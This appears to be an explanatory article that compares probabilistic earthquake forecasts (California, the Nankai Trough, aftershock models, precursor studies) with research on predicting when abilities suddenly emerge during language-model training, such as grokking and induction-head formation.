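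These figures are weighted averages over 5,760 versions of the forecast, which differ in assumptions such as how fast the faults slip and how regularly they break. For the southern San Andreas, the versions range from 17% to 93%. Versions that assume a constant hazard get a fifth of the weight, partly because some of the scientists who worked on the forecast consider elastic rebound unproven. The forecast gives the San Jacinto Fault as a whole only a 9% chance, although Burkhard and colleagues now find the highest stress on its northern end.

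### Two official answers for the Nankai Trough

Japan has faced the same disagreement between models and published both estimates. Along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, one plate slides beneath another and produces earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9. Until 2025, the government's main published estimate of the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years was about 80%.

That figure relied on how far great earthquakes lift the ground at the harbour of Murotsu. The government's experts assumed that the fault always breaks at the same stress, so a larger uplift would mean that the earthquake had released more stress and the next one would take longer to come. Burkhard and colleagues made the opposite assumption for California.

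The harbour rose by about 1.83 metres in 1707, and the next earthquake came 147 years later, in 1854. The harbour rose by 1.13 metres in that earthquake, and the next one came 92 years later, in 1946. Both intervals imply that plate motion uses up about 1.2 centimetres of uplift a year. At that rate, the 1.02-metre rise in 1946 would put the next earthquake about 83 years later, around 2029.

This apparent timing forecast relies on historical documents for its figures on the older earthquakes. The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion re-examined those figures for a revised assessment, *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), which gives the 1707 uplift a standard deviation of 51 centimetres. The same calculation from the 1707 earthquake alone gives 2061 if the true uplift was one standard deviation lower than estimated, and 2011 if it was one standard deviation higher.

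The revised assessment uses two models. One combines the uplift data with random variation in the loading, so the size of the last earthquake affects the wait but no longer fixes it. The other is the ordinary Brownian passage time model, which doesn't need uplift data and so can use a longer list of earthquakes. The Headquarters updated the results in January 2026 in *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について* (2026).

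| | With uplift data | Without uplift data |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes used | 3, since 1707 | 6, since 1361 |
| Average interval | 96.5 years | 117.4 years |
| α | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Chance within 10 years | about 0–40% | 0.2–10% |
| Chance within 30 years | 60% to 90% or more | 20–50% |

Each range is a 70% credible interval, so even if its model is right, there is a 30% chance that the true probability lies outside it. Putting the average intervals between earthquakes and the α values into the formula gives 30-year chances of about 77% and 39%. Almost all of the difference comes from the average interval, because adding 21 years to it halves the probability.

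The average interval depends in turn on which earthquakes are included in the series. The Headquarters also considered leaving out the 1605 earthquake, which would raise the average for the longer list from 117 to 146 years. Bakun and Lindh faced a similar choice over the 1934 earthquake at Parkfield.

The Headquarters states that it has no scientific basis for preferring either model. It had already calculated a lower range of 10–30% in 2013 but put it only in the explanatory notes, then moved it into the main text after comments from experts and questions in parliament. It advises officials who need to quote a number to emphasise the higher range, on the principle that people should act when in doubt. The Japan Meteorological Agency's leaflet *南海トラフの地震活動に関する長期評価の一部改訂について* (2025) explains that the figures changed because the method changed, and that the danger had not suddenly risen.

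## Next-day earthquake forecasts and the search for precursors

The forecasts for Parkfield, Cajon Pass and the Nankai Trough concern faults that have been quiet for decades, and their probabilities hardly change from year to year. After an earthquake, the chance of more earthquakes nearby jumps within seconds and then falls over the following days and years. Seismologists can forecast this change well enough that agencies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States publish the probabilities.

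### How aftershocks die away

Most large earthquakes set off smaller ones, called aftershocks. Ten days after the first earthquake there are roughly a tenth as many per day as after one day, and after 100 days a hundredth as many. This pattern is the Omori law, named after the seismologist Fusakichi Omori. In its modern form,

aftershocks per day = A / (t + c)^p,

where t is the number of days since the earthquake and A depends on its size. The constant c, a fraction of a day, keeps the rate finite at the start, and p, which is usually close to 1, sets how fast the rate falls.

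Aftershocks can have aftershocks of their own. The epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model therefore applies the Omori law to every earthquake, large or small, and adds up the results:

λ(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

- λ(t) is the expected number of earthquakes per day at time t.
- μ is the background rate, which covers earthquakes that no earlier one triggered.
- The sum Σ runs over all earlier earthquakes. Earthquake i had magnitude Mᵢ and happened at time tᵢ.
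- M₀ is the smallest magnitude that the model counts.
- K sets how many aftershocks an earthquake of magnitude M₀ produces, and α sets how steeply that number grows with magnitude.

In *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California*, Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues also let the background rate vary by location and spread each earthquake's aftershocks over the surrounding area.

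Suppose an area normally has one earthquake of magnitude 4 or above every 100 days, so μ = 0.01. Let K = 0.01, α = 1, M₀ = 4, c = 0.05 and p = 1, which are round numbers close to typical Californian values. A magnitude 7 earthquake then adds 0.01 × 10³ / (t + 0.05) = 10 / (t + 0.05) earthquakes per day t days later. That is 9.5 a day after one day, 1.0 after ten days and 0.01 after 1,000 days, when it equals the background rate.

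The expected number of aftershocks between times t₁ and t₂ is the area under this curve, 10 × ln((t₂ + 0.05) / (t₁ + 0.05)). For the first 24 hours it is 10 × ln 21, or about 30. By the Gutenberg-Richter law, one in 1,000 earthquakes above magnitude 4 reaches magnitude 7. The table includes only direct aftershocks and background earthquakes.

| Days since the magnitude 7 earthquake | Earthquakes of magnitude 4+ expected in the next 24 hours | Chance of another magnitude 7+ in the next 24 hours | Compared with a normal day |
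|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3% | 3,000 times |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.7% | 670 times |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 96 times |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.01% | 11 times |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.002% | 2 times |

After a magnitude 7 earthquake, forecasters can forecast the timing of magnitude 4 earthquakes because the trigger has already happened. At least one is 99.9% likely on the second day, although the usual wait is 100 days. The chance of another magnitude 7 that day is 3,000 times higher than usual, but still only 3%.

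### Forecasts frozen in advance

A model that fits past earthquakes well may forecast future ones badly. Modellers know what happened and can adjust their choices until the fit looks good, or leave out an earthquake that doesn't fit, as Bakun and Lindh did at Parkfield. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested models that combined several forecasting methods. Some had beaten a simple benchmark on past earthquakes, but none beat it significantly on later ones.

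The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group of scientists, avoids this problem by freezing the models before the earthquakes happen. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, describe how this worked in California. Nine research groups submitted code, which a testing centre installed and ran every day without their involvement. At midnight, each model used the earthquakes up to that moment to forecast the next 24 hours. The groups could not adjust the models' parameters during the experiment.

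The forecasts divide California into 7,682 map squares and give the expected number of earthquakes in each square for each narrow range of magnitudes. Forecasters therefore can't choose which earthquakes to count, and a forecast of high activity on a day that stays quiet counts against the model.

*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) compares these forecasts with the earthquakes that occurred. From August 2007 to August 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 forecasts, and California had 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or above, about one a week. The main results cover the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of that size. Most are versions of ETAS, versions of a similar model called STEP, or combinations of models.

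### How the number test works

The number test adds up a model's daily forecasts and checks whether the observed total falls within the range that should contain it 95% of the time. If earthquakes happened independently, the total would follow a Poisson distribution. With an expected total of λ, the chance of exactly n earthquakes would be

P(n) = λⁿ × exp(−λ) / n!,

and the standard deviation would be √λ. One version of STEP forecast 254 earthquakes over its eight years. The 95% range is about 223 to 285, and 246 came, so it passed. A version of ETAS forecast 678, with a range of about 627 to 729, and failed because only 579 came. Yet it was only 17% too high, with parameters based entirely on earthquakes before 1985. Just two of the 21 models passed this test.

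But earthquakes don't happen independently. The 20 months that included the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010 produced 214 of the 597 earthquakes, so the total for a decade depends heavily on whether it contains an earthquake like that. Bayona and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is λ/ν, with ν between 0 and 1. They estimated the variance from how much earthquake counts had varied between past periods of the same length. The ETAS version passes only if the standard deviation roughly doubles, from 26 to 51, which corresponds to a ν of about 0.26.

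With the wider ranges, 20 of the 21 models passed. (In the study's preprint, about a quarter of the models matched the number of earthquakes.) The negative binomial test is more realistic but also easy to pass. One model passed even though it overestimated the number of earthquakes by about 44%.

Fifteen of the 21 models matched the locations of the earthquakes. Some of the others spread their forecasts too widely, and some concentrated them in too few squares. Twenty matched the magnitudes. The exception was a version of STEP that gave too much weight to magnitudes between 6 and 7, but no earthquakes of that size occurred in its area.

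A separate score compares each model with a benchmark whose rates never change. A map square with λ expected earthquakes scores ln(1 − exp(−λ)) if it has an earthquake and −λ if it has none. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.26 points in a square with an earthquake and subtracts 0.09 points in a square without one, so it improves the total score only if more than about one in 26 such squares has an earthquake. Between January 2009 and September 2010, STEP and ETAS scored nearly 5.85 points per active square higher than the benchmark, equivalent to a likelihood about 350 times higher. During a swarm of earthquakes near Brawley in 2012, their lead was not statistically significant.

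### The days of the largest earthquakes

The models did worst on the days of the largest earthquakes. All the forecasts were too low on the days of the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake and two others, of magnitude 6.5 and 6.8, and on the first day of the Brawley swarm. Bayona and colleagues explain that these models give a large earthquake a low probability unless the area is already very active. But in the two weeks after most of these events, more than 80% of the models matched the daily earthquake counts. After El Mayor–Cucapah, ETAS and STEP took two days to catch up.

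Aftershock sequences also vary more than the formula implies. The magnitude 6.0 South Napa earthquake in 2014 had no aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or above. With the round numbers used earlier, the formula gives an expected five or six within two weeks and a less than 1% chance of none.

A newer model, UCERF3-ETAS, adds elastic rebound on known faults to the ETAS formula. Serafini, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts*, find that it outperforms the frozen models in most periods between 2008 and 2018. But they computed its forecasts after the fact, so this is weaker evidence than success in the original test would be. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026), in *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, find that the model's advantage over some models disappears during swarms.

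### Foreshocks

Sometimes an earthquake triggers a larger one. Seismologists then call the larger one the mainshock and relabel the earlier one a foreshock. According to USGS, they called a magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Japan in March 2011 the mainshock until a magnitude 9.1 followed two days later. Werner and colleagues call the distinction between foreshocks, mainshocks and aftershocks "subjective" and "retrospective", and the ETAS model does not use it. In the model, a foreshock is an ordinary earthquake that happened to trigger a larger one.

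The formula also gives the chance that an earthquake will be followed within a week by one at least as large. With α = 1, an earthquake one magnitude unit larger triggers ten times as many others, but each is a tenth as likely to match or exceed it in size. The two effects cancel, so the chance is K × ln(7.05/0.05), or about 5%, whatever the size of the first earthquake.

Observations agree quite well with this. USGS puts the chance of a larger earthquake nearby within a week at about 5%. *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (1985) gives a 6% chance of a larger earthquake within five days and 10 kilometres. This chance does not differ significantly between possible foreshocks of magnitude 3 and magnitude 5.

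An alarm after every possible foreshock would therefore nearly always be false. In southern California, about 6.5% of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or above are foreshocks, so roughly 14 out of 15 alarms after them would be false. Even correct alarms would often give little warning. The Southern California Earthquake Data Center's *Earthquake Information* gives a 6% chance that an earthquake will be followed by a larger one within three days, and a quarter of that chance falls within the first hour. The chance of an earthquake at least one magnitude unit larger is only 1% over the three days.

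The alarms would also miss many large earthquakes. According to the American Geosciences Institute's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock*, only about half of California's biggest earthquakes had foreshocks. Claims Journal's *Calif. Residents Can Better Know When the Shakes are Coming* (2005) reports that when the USGS began publishing daily maps of the chance of shaking in 2005, it expected the probability to rise before about half of the state's larger earthquakes. But the probability rises in the same way after earthquakes that turn out not to be foreshocks.

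A presentation to California's earthquake prediction council, *Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities*, notes that foreshocks do not seem to strongly predict the size of later earthquakes, even though the earthquake rate changes by orders of magnitude. ETAS makes the stronger assumption that an earthquake's size is independent of everything before it. If that is right, small earthquakes can raise the probability of a large one but can't show that it is coming. Predicting the date of a large earthquake would require some form of preparation that small earthquakes lack. Instruments at Parkfield recorded no clear sign of such preparation in 2004, but researchers have reported signs elsewhere.

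### Patterns in small earthquakes

In *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization* (2026), Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues searched records of small earthquakes before five large ones. They linked earthquakes that were close in time and space into families and described each family with about 100 measurements, such as how tightly it clustered and how much strain it released. An algorithm then sorted similar families into groups, which the researchers ranked by how "critical" they were, meaning how close to failure the fault appeared to be.

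| Large earthquake | When the most critical group appeared |
|---|---|
| Kahramanmaraş, Türkiye, 2023 (magnitude 7.8) | Mainly the last eight months, and briefly in 2018 |
| L'Aquila, Italy, 2009 (6.1) | Mainly the last three months, and briefly in 2006–2007 |
| Iquique, Chile, 2014 (8.1) | The last two weeks |
| Amatrice, Italy, 2016 (6.2) | No critical group |
| Noto, Japan, 2024 (7.5) | After a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023, but not just before the 2024 one |

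Karimpouli and colleagues chose the first three cases because earlier studies had found unusual activity before them. At Amatrice, the pattern changed in the two months before the earthquake, but the same pattern had appeared in earlier months and years with no large earthquake afterwards.

In a test closer to a forecast, they also fitted the groups to the early part of each record, then added later families one at a time and checked whether each required a new group. A new group became necessary from mid-2022 for Kahramanmaraş, about a month before the L'Aquila earthquake, and about two weeks before the Iquique earthquake. But the researchers already knew when each earthquake had struck, and the method needs an expert to judge how critical a new group is.

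The study gives no false-alarm rate, and one could hardly be estimated from its records, because they all end in a large earthquake. Suppose a region has a large earthquake once a century and the pattern appears before 60% of them, as in three of these five cases. If the pattern also appears once a decade without a large earthquake following, there would be 6 correct alarms and 100 false ones in 1,000 years. An alarm would be right about 6% of the time, no better than treating every earthquake as a possible foreshock. If false alarms came only once a century, it would be right 38% of the time.

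Researchers would need about 300 years of records with no false alarms, such as ten years from each of 30 regions, to show with 95% confidence that false alarms are that rare. The five records in the study total about 24 years.

### Slow slip before earthquakes

Faults can also creep, slipping too slowly to shake the ground. *How Science Is Using AI to Translate the Nonstop Chatter* (Lowry, 2025) reports on a lecture by the geophysicist Zachary Ross about several magnitude 4 earthquakes near Westmorland, California, in 2020. Using sensitive GPS measurements, Ross's team found that creep began about 12 hours before each of the three earthquakes they modelled. Ross cautioned that the creep gives no information about magnitude. Three moderate earthquakes in one place are too few to show that creep usually precedes earthquakes, and Lowry does not report how often creep occurs without one.

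Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet ran a much larger search in 2023, using 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above. Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, explain the method and answer its critics. For each GPS station, they calculated how the ground would move if the fault had already begun to slip where the earthquake later started. They then compared this expected movement g with the recorded movement u and added up the results for all stations and earthquakes:

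S(t) = Σ (u(t) · g) / σ².

The product u · g is positive when a station moves in the expected direction, and dividing by σ², the square of the noise level, gives noisy stations less weight. Random errors should largely cancel in the sum, while slip on the faults should make it grow. The sum showed no clear pattern for 46 hours and then rose during the last two. Owen (2023) reports in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* that only 0.03% of 100,000 random time windows looked similar.

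Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard objected that stations in the same GPS network share some of their noise, so it may not cancel out. When they subtracted the shared noise, the signal disappeared. Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations to estimate that noise. They also found that the signal is much weaker without the three earthquakes that contribute most to the sum, although those are also the best recorded.

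To defend their result, they added an artificial slip signal to real noise and found that subtracting the shared noise could erase that signal too. This is only a partial defence, because with noise from other times the subtraction usually made the artificial signal clearer. They also estimate from past records that the chance of shared noise producing such a signal is well below 1%, but the dispute remains open.

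Even if the signal is real, Bletery and Nocquet consider it undetectable before individual earthquakes. They could find it only by lining up records from many earthquakes whose times and places they already knew. The geophysicist Roland Bürgmann, quoted in SciTechDaily, says it is unclear whether such slip is distinctive of large earthquakes. Bletery and Nocquet also note that researchers routinely observe similar slow slip when no earthquake follows.

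The 0.03% figure applies to the combined records, so it isn't a false-alarm rate for any one fault. Even a detector that did achieve that rate on a single fault would raise about 1.3 false alarms a year, because a year contains about 4,400 two-hour windows. If the fault breaks once a century, that is about 130 false alarms for every earthquake.

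## Abilities that appear suddenly during training

Seismologists can't rerun a fault's history, so they often have to work from five or six earthquakes. AI researchers can train the same small model hundreds of times and record what happens inside it. They can also build models that can't develop a given ability and check whether a warning method still predicts it.

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, a program gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and changes the parameters to reduce this error, called the loss. The average loss usually falls smoothly, even when a particular ability appears suddenly.

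### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an extreme case in *Grokking*. They trained small models to fill in tables of clock-like arithmetic, such as division with numbers that wrap around to 0 after 96. In one run, the model trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only around step one million. They named this delayed jump grokking.

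The delay grows sharply as the amount of training data shrinks. In another task, when models trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the delay about six times as long.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that grokking in this form occurs mainly with small artificial datasets, so most developers will never encounter it. But it is simple enough that researchers can sometimes calculate when the jump will happen.

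Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, do this for a model that sorts examples into two classes. Each example has one weak but perfectly reliable feature and hundreds of irrelevant ones. The model quickly fits its training examples with the irrelevant features, some of which match the right answers by coincidence. It comes to rely on the reliable feature much more slowly. If θ is the contribution of that feature, it grows approximately as

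dθ/ds = θ × (1 − β − θ).

The variable s is training time, in units that get longer as the reliable feature gets weaker. β reflects weight decay, a common training setting that pulls parameters towards zero. θ grows exponentially at first and then levels off at 1 − β. Starting from θ₀, it reaches a level δ at

s = 1/(1 − β) × ln[(1 − β − θ₀) × δ / (θ₀ × (1 − β − δ))].

In one of their settings, the model needs θ = 0.83 to classify 95% of new examples correctly. From a starting value of 0.001, the formula predicts the jump at 8.5 time units without weight decay, 10.3 with a weight decay of β = 0.1, and 13.3 with β = 0.16. If β is 0.17 or more, θ levels off below 0.83 and the jump never happens. The predicted times agreed with their simulations. This is the load-and-threshold model with the starting level, the threshold and the law of growth all known.

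Most networks have no known law of this kind, so forecasters must look for precursors. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) tracks the distance between a model's internal representations of different answers, divided by the spread among examples that share an answer. The alarm goes off when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala tested it on eight runs that differed only in their random seed, which determines random choices in training such as the initial parameters. The jump came between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps earlier. The standard deviation was about 470 steps for the jump's timing and 250 for the lead time, so the alarm roughly halved the uncertainty about when the jump would come.

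All eight runs eventually made the jump, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The lead time varied between tasks, from 400 steps for addition to 14,800 for combining permutations. Another candidate signal, a fall in the overall size of the parameters, came after the jump in all eight runs.

### Induction heads

Full-sized language models also change suddenly early in training. These models are transformers, whose attention heads let them draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley".

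This takes two heads in different layers of the model:

- A *previous-token head* adds to each token information about the token before it, so "Dursley" now carries a mark that it followed "Mrs".
- The *induction head* looks for a token with the mark "followed Mrs" and raises the probability that the same token comes next.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for a large model. In the same window, the benefit a model gets from earlier text more than doubles, and the training loss has a visible bump. Ordinary one-layer models never go through this change, but one-layer models did when the researchers modified the design so that a single layer could form induction heads. This suggests that the heads cause the gain, at least in small models. *On the Emergence of Induction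 Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the fall in loss in a minimal model to the formation of the induction head.

Olsson and colleagues considered such changes important for safety because dangerous behaviour could appear just as abruptly.

Developers can estimate when induction heads will form before they start training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different settings and fitted the equation

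steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of passages in each batch and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the heads should form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages, they should form after about 780 steps, but those steps contain around 400 million tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference. The predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

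### Thirty runs with identical settings

The equation gives the same predicted time of emergence for every run with the same settings. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether a precursor could predict when an ability would emerge in each individual run. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language that contained repeated sequences, changing only the random seed.

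The event was a model learning to copy. Howe defined it as the first time that, in two consecutive tests, repetition made the model assign about seven times as much probability to the right token. This happened between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor was the formation of a previous-token head, which an induction head needs in order to work. The alarm went off when a score for how strongly a first-layer head attended to the previous token reached 0.10.

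The alarms came in almost the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means identical order. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of training.

A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. In at least one run, it triggered after the event. A high rank correlation does not show that a rule can forecast, because a rule that detects each event as it happens will also put the runs in the right order. The models' small early improvements at copying did not predict when the event would happen (rank correlation −0.03).

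Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast window of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Every event in the other 15 runs fell inside it. The window is 300 steps wide, around 5% of the usual wait, so this is a timing forecast. Without the alarm, someone who had seen all 30 runs could have given only the full range of 1,750 steps.

Howe then tested the method on new runs with different settings, freezing the rule before each test, as the earthquake forecasters in California did.

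| What changed | Forecast window | Events inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, fewer repetitions | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| A different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

The last test uses a different rule because the original one, a fixed window, had failed. In a separate experiment, Howe halved the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, and the lead time more than doubled. Halving the batch size had a similar effect. The fixed window had worked in the first two tests only because their changes barely affected the pace of training.

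In 80 runs with various settings, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, so the event came at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Howe found this pattern after the fact and then tested it on the five new runs. Five successes are modest evidence, because a window that catches only 70% of events would catch all five about one time in six.

The new rule also gives a much wider window: after an alarm at step 5,500, it gives steps 6,105 to 7,480, while the original rule gives steps 6,325 to 6,625. With Howe's original settings, the new window is only slightly better than knowing the range across seeds. But the new rule can be used where nobody has trained a model with the same settings before, as long as the 84% pattern holds, and Howe does not know why it does.

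The precursor also came first in the larger models that Howe checked. After one billion tokens of training, a version of OLMo-2, an openly released language model, had a previous-token head but could not yet copy. It could copy by the 21-billion-token checkpoint. Released models like this can't be used to test the timing rule because their developers saved too few checkpoints and usually published only one run per setting.

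### Testing alarms on runs that can't succeed

Howe could count false alarms using models that would never learn to copy, a test earthquake science lacks because nobody can build a fault that will never break. Ten of these models were trained on the same language without any repeated sequences, so they had nothing to gain from copying. Another five had only one layer, which makes an induction head impossible.

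The alarm did not go off in any of these 15 capability-blocked runs. Howe had expected it to go off in the runs without repetition, but the previous-token head, which is useful only for copying in this language, never formed in those runs.

Howe therefore designed a language to trigger false alarms. Each next token depended on both the current token and the one before it, so a previous-token head improved predictions even if the model never learned to copy. Howe trained ten more blocked models on this language, and the alarm went off for all of them. The head was necessary but not sufficient for copying, much as the full slip deficit at Parkfield was necessary but not sufficient for an earthquake.

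To fix the alarm, Howe required both a previous-token head and some early improvement at copying to appear in the same test. Early improvement at copying alone also gave false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs with the trap language or the ten runs with the ordinary language but no repetition. In ten trap-language runs that could learn to copy, it put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified the combination before seeing these results.

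Howe reports that the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 9%. It is even less certain that the blocked runs include the right kinds of trap, because the simple alarm also made no errors until Howe built a language that could fool it.

Howe's tests of grokking alarms, on 466 runs, show other ways in which a promising result can fail:

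- One rule gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms, but stopped working when Howe changed the training method. It relied on background conditions that the change had disrupted.
- Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a fresh test, it raised false alarms and turned out to be detecting mainly Howe's own changes to the training.
- For one set of arithmetic tasks, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%. The blocked runs showed more signs of progress than the successful runs did before their jumps.

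Howe does not claim that the copying result extends to frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. The result covers a single ability, and the experiments used artificial languages and models with at most two layers. Earlier research had already identified the precursor to copying, but nobody knows of a precursor for most of the abilities that worry safety researchers.

### Jumps that only some runs make

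All 30 of Howe's original runs learned to copy, so the seed affected only when they learned. For some other abilities, the seed affects whether a model learns them at all. This helps explain an older dispute about whether larger models gain abilities suddenly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but a version with 13 billion parameters did much better. The paper argues that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

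Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied the next year, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a test gives credit only if all ten digits of an answer are right. As a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The score seems to jump, although the underlying skill has improved steadily. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that some jumps remain when researchers use continuous scores.

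Most of the evidence in this dispute came from one training run at each model size. For one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

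Models with too few layers never succeeded. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, and their share then grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model at each size would often see a sudden jump because one run landed in the failing cluster and the next in the successful one.

To check that the all-or-nothing score had not created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, and the clusters remained. An individual model either has the ability or lacks it, but the probability of having it changes smoothly over most of the range of sizes.

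To see how this affects a forecast, suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, and the chance that a run succeeds rises steadily with size.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that the ability first appears at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 22% |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 9% |

The middle column gives the hazard rate for each model size. Even a developer who knew these rates exactly could not predict the size at which the ability would first appear. The ability might also disappear again, since the fourth model has a 30% chance of failing even if the third succeeds.

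### Exam questions and grammar

Training a large model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a released language model with about half a billion parameters. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values and trained it further. They did this 80 times, with different random values each time. The training text mixed news with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

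| Share of exam questions in the training text | Result across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most score close to 0%, because they don't answer in the required format |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All score around 25% or above |

With 10% exam questions, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently scored around 25% or above. More relevant data and a bigger model therefore both raised the chance of success until nearly every run succeeded. Much of the jump in this experiment came from learning to answer in the right format, and many of the successful runs did no better than guessing. Replacing only the last layers may also produce different variation from training whole models separately.

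The general training loss formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 runs, while the loss on the exam questions formed several. A developer who monitored only the general loss would not see that the runs had split into two groups.

Chance can still affect which rule a model learns, even with plenty of suitable data. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model can wrongly learn to move the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Both rules give the right answers on the training questions. The researchers varied the share of other training sentences that favoured the correct rule. When 90% did, most six-layer models scored 100% on new questions that distinguish the rules, but some scored 0%. Even when all of them did, some runs learned the wrong rule.

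Copying and long addition therefore allow different forecasts. Before training starts, a developer can use the batch size and passage length to estimate when copying will appear, then narrow that estimate during the run when the precursor appears. For long addition at an intermediate model size, the developer can give only a probability that the run will succeed.

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, so a precursor might still predict, partway through training, which cluster a run will end up in. Their failed runs would be a good test for such a precursor because they have the same design and training data as the successful runs. An alarm therefore could not pass the test just by detecting that someone had blocked the ability.

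### Forecasts for a single frontier run

A company usually trains a frontier model at full size only once, so it can't measure how much the result depends on the seed, and it has no blocked version to test for false alarms. Howe suggests calibrating the alarm on a group of models with different seeds, including blocked ones and traps, and then freezing the rule before the main run. The company would have to repeat the calibration after any change that could alter the pace of training.

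Suppose this works, the main run lasts 100 days, and the alarm goes off on day 40. If Howe's ratios hold at that scale, the ability should appear between days 44 and 54, which is enough time to prepare tests or tighten security. The notice is much shorter for an ability that appears early. Induction heads form 1–2% of the way through a large run, which would be day one or two, and the alarm would come only about four to eight hours before them.

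If the alarm has not gone off by day 80, the ability should not appear before about day 89. This holds only if the precursor is necessary, and a large model might acquire the same ability through a different mechanism that the alarm does not track.

If no precursor is known, a company could train many small models and count how many acquire the ability. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some runs succeeded at model sizes well below those at which most runs did, so a few successes among small models could be an early warning about larger ones. A single small run would probably miss this warning. If 5% of runs succeed, a company needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

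Extrapolating the success rate of small runs to the full-sized model is risky. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that the success rate fell over one range as models got wider, then rose again. Small runs can show that a model can learn an ability, but the chance that the one large run will produce it remains uncertain.

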